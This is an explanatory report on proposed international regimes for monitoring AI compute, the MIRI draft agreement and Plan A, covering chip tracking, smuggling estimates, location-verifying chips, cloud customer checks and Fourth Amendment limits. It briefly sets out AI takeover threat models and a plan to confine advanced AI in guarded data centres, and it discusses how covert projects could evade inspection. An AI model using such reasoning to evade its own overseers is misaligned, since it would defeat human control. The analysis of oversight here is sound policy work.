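# Civil liberties and state-capacity objections to a global AI monitoring regime

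## What a global AI monitoring regime would do

A global AI monitoring regime is a proposed set of rules, inspections and penalties through which governments would jointly oversee the development of artificial intelligence. They would track the specialised chips that AI runs on, check how the largest data centres use them, restrict some kinds of research, and act against countries or companies that broke the rules. Most proponents worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they expect companies to build before anyone knows how to control it. The main objections come from critics who think the regime would invade privacy and strengthen authoritarian rule, and from others who doubt that any bureaucracy could run it.

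### Compute, and why chips are the point of control

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text or other data, and computers gradually adjust the weights to improve its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both training and inference use computing power, or compute. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

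Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). Hardware is usually compared with the H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia, which in practice performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. One H100 would therefore need about 300 years to train DeepSeek-R1, while ten thousand would need about twelve days. This is why developers pack thousands of chips into data centres.

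Chips are attractive to regulators because, unlike algorithms and datasets, they cannot be copied almost for free. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, names the few companies that matter: Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. An Nvidia H100 chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The biggest data centres are hard to hide because they draw as much electricity as a power plant produces.

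### The MIRI agreement and Plan A

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, want to halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades, to prevent a superintelligence that nobody can control from causing human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models.

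The draft would also bar anyone from keeping chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about 18 days to reach 10^22. The limit would therefore strongly hinder the forbidden runs but do little to stop undeclared medium-sized runs.

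Chip limits would also become less effective over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce what takes 10^24 now, and eventually home computers would be enough. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. MIRI's researchers say that restricting research is usually a mistake, but that they see no way to avoid it here.

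The other proposal is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. Most people call it by its subtitle, Plan A. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will follow it. Plan A is meant to prevent two harms, a takeover by uncontrolled AI and the concentration of power in whichever company or government wins the race to build it. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

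Plan A assumes that the United States and China will each try to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move nearly all chips into secure data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. Then, from the early 2030s, both would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the most gifted humans. Those systems, confined to guarded data centres, would work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

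MIRI would halt AI development until the science of alignment catches up, because nobody can say in advance what scale of training is dangerous. The Plan A team fears that a halt would not last. Astral Codex Ten cites the example of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. On this view, an agreement would last perhaps a decade or two, and governments should use that time productively. Much of the disagreement is about whether solving alignment would take longer than a treaty would last.

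The two plans also differ on research. Plan A includes steps to slow algorithmic progress, but it requires companies to publish the algorithms they develop. When a reader urged a ban on sharing such knowledge, one of the plan's authors replied, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, that restricting speech would probably damage the public's ability to judge how risky AI is. He was open to a ban if there were the political will for it and a way to limit that damage. Plan A would, however, stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, after 2030.

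### The working parts

Any regime of this kind has to carry out the same seven functions, but the two plans do so differently. The Plan A column draws mainly on the list of chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

| Function | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Police and intelligence agencies locate existing chips; officials follow new ones from the factory | Auditors watch the factories and trace past sales; the planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips |
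| Identifying customers | Mandatory reporting; export controls aimed at states outside the agreement | Buyers register with the government and need its permission to resell |
| Checking computation | Inspectors establish whether chips are training or running models, and at what scale | Data centres that train AI publish the size of their runs and prove which code they are running |
| Restricting research | Legal bans on work towards superintelligence or against verification | Open publication of algorithms, with bans on practices that governments agree are unsafe |
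| Inspecting | Continuous physical access to chips; interviews with researchers | American auditors in Chinese data centres, and the reverse |
| Judging | A US–China Executive Council, which may admit other states | National regulators, with the two presidents bargaining over hard cases |
| Enforcing | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | A mechanism that lets either government halt the chips |

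These functions affect very different groups of people. Chip tracking affects a handful of manufacturers and some large customers. The research restrictions limit what individual scientists may work on, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Checking computation could affect everyone who uses AI, depending on how inspectors do it and what they can read. Neither plan as written calls for watching ordinary people in their homes, unlike the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sketch of a society in which everybody wears a recording device. It is less clear whether the regime could stay within those limits as chips and algorithms improve.

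### The two objections

The civil-liberties objection is about the power officials would gain from a regime that worked, one that let them find the chips and see what the data centres were doing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, bases this argument on the planners' own expectations. Plan A would give governments physical access to the data flowing through AI chips, in a form they could read. The planners also expect AI to be used in nearly all of business, politics and private life. If both things hold, a government could read nearly everything, and it could later drop the plan's privacy promises because they are a separate component.

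Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept part of the civil-liberties objection. They list centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers as things a government might abuse. But they argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up in control of a superintelligence, with little to stop them from making their power permanent. On that argument, critics have to show that monitoring is more dangerous to freedom than an unmonitored race, or that some third course is better than both.

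The state-capacity objection is that the regime would not work. State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its own rules, and it depends on staff, skill, money, information and authority. An inspectorate might fail to hire people who understand the hardware. It might never learn of a hidden data centre, or might lack the power to close one it found. It might also be unable to reach decisions. The critique of Plan A emphasizes this last problem, because the plan describes in detail how each country could cripple the other's computing but offers almost no procedure for settling disputes before that point. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that he would welcome a better design, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would be better than no arrangement.

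A monitoring regime may be useful even if its detection is imperfect. The planners assume that China hides 1.5% of its compute and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that this covert project would still need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Showing that inspectors would miss some chips is therefore not enough to refute the plan. The objection would be much stronger if critics could show that inspectors would miss a fifth of the chips, or that a better algorithm could make the hidden chips far more productive.

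The two kinds of objection dispute different parts of the same calculation. Suppose a regime lowers the probability of a catastrophe by p, the catastrophe would do harm B, and the regime itself does harm C through lost liberty and spending. The regime is worth having if p × B is greater than C. State-capacity critics say that p is close to zero. Civil-liberties critics say that C is far larger than the planners admit. Defenders rely heavily on B, because extinction is so bad that a small p might justify a large C. Without a limit, that reasoning would excuse almost any intrusion that had a slight chance of helping.

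The two objections are hard to combine at full strength, because a government too clumsy to find a warehouse holding hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips is unlikely to gain total control over its citizens. Their remedies also conflict. More inspectors, deeper access and help from intelligence agencies would make violations easier to find, but each would add to what officials can learn about people who have done nothing wrong. Deleting data quickly and keeping inspectors' powers narrow would protect those people, but would also make a covert project easier to hide.

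Yet both objections can be true of the same agency. Registration and inspection first affect those who comply, while a covert project avoids registering. An inspectorate could therefore collect a lot of information about law-abiding companies and their customers and still miss the violator, which in the terms above means a high C and a low p. Astral Codex Ten recounts a small example from a private company. OpenAI's monitoring of private conversations led it to ban a user's ChatGPT account over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided against it. Months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Canada.

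### How much of this exists in late 2026

No government or international body runs a regime of this kind, and the United States opposes creating one. Its officials have raised both the civil liberties and state-capacity objections. In New Delhi in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether, according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and central authorities, and that policies made in the name of safety raised the danger that someone would use AI tools for tyranny.

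President Trump repeated the rejection before the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him dismissing any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework to manage its risks. Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that each country should make its own laws. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he pointed to the administration's work with AI companies on testing new models, which is a domestic arrangement. China has been more accommodating. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

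The UN so far has a panel and a forum. The United Nations describes its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence for governments. According to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, the panel's main warning in its first report is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the co-chairs produced a summary of the discussion. Officials had said beforehand that the Dialogue would complement other initiatives and not centralise governance, and Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*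 adds that the Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

Talks between Washington and Beijing matter more, because both plans depend on those two governments. In September 2026 the two countries discussed AI for the first time within their regular economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported from a Chinese ministry briefing. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced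 models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help both countries, but it would not let either inspect the other's data centres.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The United States still restricts China's access to chips unilaterally. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data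 centres abroad, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

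## Finding and tracking AI chips

Inspectors cannot check what a data centre is computing if they do not know it exists, so enforcing any limit on AI training depends on knowing where the chips are. Chips are easiest to track at the factory, where monitoring affects few people. Tracking becomes harder and affects more people as the chips move further from the factory.

### From the factory to the buyer

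In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten explains, chip factories and buyers would register with the government, and factories would ship only to licensed customers. Officials could then match the chips that left the factory against those that arrived at approved data centres. To do this, they would need a count of chips, an owner and an address, but they would not learn what the chips compute or who uses them.

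Most governments could easily monitor a handful of factories, but a factory that accounts for every chip can still supply a buyer it shouldn't. The US investigated TSMC over chips it had made for Huawei, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Resales are even harder to track, because officials may see only a chip's first sale unless they are told of later ones. CNAS recommended that US officials demand notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which they could do under existing law.

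### Finding the chips already sold

Chips sold before an agreement are a bigger problem, which Scher and colleagues address in an appendix. Under their plan, anyone with a cluster (a set of chips, usually linked together) more powerful than 16 H100s would have to declare it from the first day. Officials would search for undeclared clusters, starting with the largest. Owners would keep their chips, but clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to secured sites. To make this easier, governments could buy the chips or subsidise the owners' electricity.

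The table gives the deadlines and the search methods that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful within a country. The power figures assume 700 watts for each H100, and the training times assume 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding it | Best methods, besides declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 3 days | Day 1 | Sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
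| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 29 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 289 days | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, buyouts, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 5 years | Year 2 | Buyouts, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

A satellite can pick out a building with 10,000 chips by its substation and waste heat. Sixteen chips use about as much electricity as 16 American homes, which is too little for a satellite to detect. To find clusters that small, police would depend on informants, repairers, and officers posing as buyers or sellers.

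Searching for AI chips intrudes more on civil liberties as the clusters get smaller. Officials can find large clusters in satellite photographs of industrial sites, which reveal nothing about anyone's private life. Finding smaller ones can require undercover officers in the chip trade, who will meet many resellers who have broken no law.

The deadlines also leave a gap, because someone who hid just under 1,000 H100s might escape discovery until day 100 but would need only about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would already be breaking the law by not declaring the cluster, and the resulting model would have had less training than DeepSeek-R1. The gap would matter much more if algorithms had improved by the time an agreement took effect.

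Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most of the world's chips quickly, even if finding most of the clusters takes much longer, because a few huge facilities hold a large share of the chips. They base this on a curve fitted to the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists more than 500 systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the dataset leaves out small clusters by design. Inspectors with sales records and electricity data would find far more than researchers working from public sources, but how much more is a guess because no government has tried a search like this.

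### What US export controls have achieved

US export controls are the closest thing to a working system for finding and tracking AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences and investigates violations.

Chip smuggling into China was small at first. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips would be smuggled in that year. For 2024, CNAS estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

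Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports allege were diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of resellers in China by the amount each one sold. The two results overlap, which is some reassurance, but both depend heavily on guesswork. The researchers used a median of 25% for the share of diverted chips that are detected, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Courts have also not yet tested most of the allegations. Still, even the low end of the range would be a serious failure for a system meant to keep those chips out of China.

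The largest prosecution concerns the American server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged people at the company, including a co-founder, over $2.5 billion worth of servers that allegedly went to a front company for delivery to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. CNAS noted that prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over $390 million worth of servers. Other American cases from 2025 are much smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s, and Epoch AI also lists a case of about 1,600 H100s and one of 400 older A100 chips.

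An inspection can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it counted about 86,000, leaving a gap of 50,000 processors worth about $1.7 billion. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and no charges have been brought over the missing chips.

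BIS has few people for this work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that the bureau grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, when 9% were vacant. More than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with other threats to technology supply chains. The audit also found no long-term staffing plan. The bureau had drawn one up in 2016 but soon stopped mentioning it in its budget requests, and the employees who had worked on it had left by the time of the audit.

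Each enforcement agent at the Bureau of Industry and Security carried an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, according to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). In July 2026, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress to expand the enforcement unit, which he said should be "orders of magnitude larger" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He wanted to increase its positions from 299 to 669, its budget from $122 million to $301 million, and its officers stationed overseas from 25 to 65. The whole bureau had a budget of $235 million for 2026 and requested $450 million for 2027 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*).

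Congress has not settled the matter. Federal funding runs out after 11 December, and negotiators were discussing an extension of roughly three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Such extensions usually keep agencies close to their old budgets. Money is only part of the difficulty. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes heavy staff turnover and slower licensing.

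Kessler could point to some success, as the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the three settlements he named were with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment ($252 million), Cadence over design software ($95 million), and Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software ($36 million). All three are large companies with a great deal to lose in the United States, whereas a front company in a third country can close and reopen under another name.

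Congress may also pay for tips. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill, described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. This would help the bureau learn of hidden shipments, but it would also give more leads to agents who already have more than they can follow.

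Supporters of a monitoring regime can fairly answer that Washington has put little effort into enforcement. The enforcement unit's $122 million would buy about 3,000 H100s at $40,000 each, and CNAS expects that a bigger budget for the bureau would pay for itself in fines. The bureau also works without Beijing's help, and selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. Under Plan A or the MIRI agreement, Chinese police would be looking for the chips too.

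That advantage disappears if the Chinese government is hiding the chips, since a state can conceal far more than a smuggler can. The American experience is therefore good evidence that licensing alone does not keep track of chips. It is weaker evidence about a regime with foreign inspectors in both countries.

### How much a covert project could hide

Plan A predicts much better chip tracking than BIS has achieved. It expects 98.5% of existing chips to be located. It also considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal, and gives 80% confidence that this effort would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. That range assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, so a critic who doubts American state capacity has no reason to accept it.

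A given percentage of China's compute is also much smaller than the same percentage of the world's. Astral Codex Ten says the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, as Epoch AI estimates, China has about 9% of the world total. If that share lasted, a project with 1.4% of the world's compute would have about 15% of China's. A project that hid 1.5% of China's compute would be near the bottom of the planners' range.

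Even a small share of the world's AI chips provides a lot of computing power. The planners expect the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Their median estimate for a covert project was 1.5 million, before they allowed for the chance of detection. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 6 × 10^20 and would reach MIRI's training limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 minutes. Chips scattered among secret sites would work together less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed, the run would take less than five hours.

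A hidden stock of that size would cause the MIRI agreement to fail. Scher and colleagues say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of all chips. This is why they insist on searching for existing chips, even though newly produced chips will soon far outnumber them.

Plan A lets the monitored projects advance, so the covert project's speed matters relative to theirs. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly half of the world's 200 million are used for monitored AI research. The monitored projects therefore have 200 times as much compute for research, and the covert project would need almost 17 years to match one month of their computation. The planners regard compute as a main driver of progress, so they expect the covert project to need more than a decade. With 1.5 million chips, however, it could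 match the same month of computation in only five and a half years.

The estimate is weakest on algorithms, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research and a covert project could read it. The planners would therefore hold back algorithmic progress and raise capabilities mainly by adding chips in monitored data centres. One critic replied that a human brain may need only about 10^15 operations a second. On that assumption, 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents could run some 600,000 programs as capable as a person, if someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain. Nobody has one, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. But the decade that Plan A is meant to gain depends on the covert project not finding an algorithm close to that efficient.

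Smugglers may already have moved enough chips for such a project. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than the covert project has in the scenario. Many of these chips are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors could find them. The rest would be the hardest to trace, because their paper trail ends in another country.

### Chips that report where they are

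Officials would depend less on paper trails and informants if each chip could prove its own location. One way to do this is for a trusted server to send the chip a message that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored in its hardware, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This is too crude to identify a building, but it can be enough to rule out a country. CNAS proposed that American officials require foreign owners to use software to prove periodically that their chips are not in China.

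Congress is close to making something like this compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before export or transfer abroad, according to the summary in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro charges. Support grew in November, when Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Beijing calls the espionage claims unfounded.

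On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, Eastland reported the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill is not yet law because both chambers still have to pass the package, which they have done every year for half a century.

American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, but only those under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The Act would require tracking for every exported chip of the covered types, whether or not anyone suspected the buyer. A global regime would extend that requirement to American owners.

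In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building controls into chips in a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets an outsider turn it off. Reber argued that any such feature is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will eventually exploit, and cited the Clipper chip, a failed American attempt in the 1990s to build government access into encrypted telephones. He accepted software that the owner chooses to install and controls, such as the feature that locates a lost phone. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the American government can control.

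On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained back doors. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. The episode suggests that Beijing would treat location reporting run by the United States alone as espionage, so a joint regime would need a design that experts from both countries could take apart and check.

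A chip's location reveals much less than the contents of its computations. A data centre's customers would lose no privacy if a government learned which country its chips were in. The greater risk is function creep, the use of a surveillance power for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Once chips must report their location to an outside authority, a later government could require them to send other data too, or add a command that shuts them down.

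The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that being able to detect smuggling could also benefit freedom, because officials could then relax export limits and let more countries buy chips in larger quantities.

Location reporting would be least effective against the most dangerous violator, a state running a covert AI project. Scher and colleagues note that today's chips would need new firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware, and that owners could decline to install it. They also don't think the security of current chips would withstand a determined government. They would therefore use location reporting only as a supplement, mainly against private offenders. To persuade owners to accept it, they would build it into the updates that fix security flaws. Honest owners would then have to accept tracking or run vulnerable machines, while a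 covert state project could refuse the update.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responded to the surveillance objection in July 2026 by comparing AI chips to controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. In the United States, factories that make these drugs register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies that buy the drugs do the same, and must also show that they are secure against theft. Few people call this system Orwellian. Alexander argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

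He thinks the burden would fall on the chip industry and hardly at all on citizens. He guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the middle to about the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying their regulations are. Prices might rise by a few percent, while the cost of a given amount of computing power already falls by 30% a year. He notes that the Trump administration imposed rules on chip buyers, including identity checks, in January 2026, and that none of the people who call Plan A tyrannical seem to have objected.

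The comparison works well for factories and large buyers but less well for privacy, because the medicines system keeps records on ordinary people. Alexander mentions that pharmacies enter every sale in a database that any doctor in the state can consult. A chip registry would be less intrusive, because its entries would be mostly companies and even MIRI's stricter agreement would never require someone with a single H100 to register it.

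Alexander also concedes that drug laws have a far worse side. The ban on cocaine led to unannounced police raids, street searches, and the growth of violent cartels. The question is whether chip controls would resemble the regulation of Xanax or the prohibition of cocaine.

Several differences between AI chips and drugs favour Alexander's side. Millions of people want cocaine, and each can hide a dose in a pocket, whereas a useful quantity of AI chips fills racks, needs cooling and appeals to few organisations. The police would therefore have no reason to search people in the street. But a black market in chips already exists, and Epoch AI reports that prices there may be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. MIRI's proposals for finding small clusters include undercover sales and the infiltration of smuggling networks, which are familiar methods of drug enforcement.

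Plan A can also tolerate less leakage than controls on Xanax can. Those controls can be worth having even if much of the drug reaches people without prescriptions, because each stolen bottle does limited harm. Plan A needs to account for nearly every chip, since a few percent of the world's supply could be enough for a dangerous covert project. If inspectors fell short, the government would face pressure to search harder, and only informants and undercover officers could find the chips still missing.

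## Identity checks on chip buyers and cloud customers

A register of chips shows officials who owns the hardware, but many AI developers rent it over the internet from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To learn who is training a model on rented chips, a government needs the cloud company's customer records. A monitoring regime would therefore require identity checks, in which anyone selling chips or computing time must establish and record who the customer is.

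### What companies would record and report

The most detailed American plan for identifying cloud customers never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule, would have made American cloud providers collect every customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers and means of payment, and log the IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) from which customers used their accounts. Providers would have used these details to determine which customers were foreign, and verified only those customers' identities. If a customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or substantially controlled it. Providers would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

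Most of this information would have stayed with the cloud company. Each company would have sent the Commerce Department a description of its checking procedures and a yearly statement of how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. If a foreigner trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the company would have reported the training run to the department, along with the customer's name and contact, payment and IP details.

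The department estimated that each check would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Its estimates of the number of checks ranged from 2,000 a year (20 firms with 100 new accounts each) to 1.8 million (1,837 firms with 1,000 each). On the high estimate, firms would have spent slightly more on updating their written procedures ($73 million a year) than on checking customers ($72 million). Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought the scheme would fail because skilled attackers know how to get past identity checks.

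Consultation on the draft closed in April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training-run reports. The identity checks rested mainly on an older order from his first term, but Digital Policy Alert's tracker, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, listed no further steps on the draft as of April 2026.

By then the bureau had also attached customer checks to the sale of chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, lets American exporters apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips there, sales the bureau had normally refused. The applicant must describe how the Chinese buyer will check its own customers, so that no military user or blacklisted company can use the chips remotely. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the applicant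 must also give the US government a list of the intended remote users, whatever their size, from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless the bureau agrees.

The January rule gave Americans little reason to feel watched, because it relaxed a near-ban on chip sales and the people whose names it sends to Washington are mostly customers of Chinese data centres. This weakens Scott Alexander's point that nobody who calls Plan A tyrannical objected to the rule.

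In November 2026 the bureau extended the checks to data centres anywhere in the world. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. TechCrunch calculated that the threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not provide the information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

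The bureau may lack the legal authority for this. It previously advised that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill to extend them to remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### What the Fourth Amendment allows

A global regime would extend such duties to American customers, who have constitutional rights against their own government, including the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) argues that officials may collect figures on how much computing power a customer uses, but that the amendment probably protects encrypted content.

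The amendment restrains only the government, so a cloud company may search its customers' files for its own reasons. If it searches mainly to help the police, courts treat it as a government agent and the amendment applies. The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to search. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that Google, which searched voluntarily, was not a government agent. Lu thinks cloud companies would have been in the same position as Google under the 2024 draft, because they would have had to report only the training runs they knew about.

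That may be too generous to the draft. The bureau defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, and it could infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. It also planned penalties for companies that should have known about a reportable run, so a cautious company would have started looking for such runs. Lu herself observes that the duty to report depended on what a model could be used for, and a company may be unable to judge that without examining the customer's data.

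A search also has to invade an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Cloud customers can encrypt their files and keep the only key. They can also use confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it, so the data centre's operator cannot read it. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which the amendment has never protected. Lu replies that nobody can guess a modern key or work it out from general knowledge. She adds that the Supreme Court has since given digital data more protection, for example by requiring a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. No court has yet settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud.

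The main obstacle to Lu's argument is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied it to the phone numbers a caller dials, though not to the conversation. Lu expects courts to treat payment records, usage logs and the amount of computing power bought like dialled numbers, because cloud companies already use this information to run their businesses. She does not think the doctrine covers encrypted content. In 2018 the Court declined to apply it to phone-location records, partly because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone.

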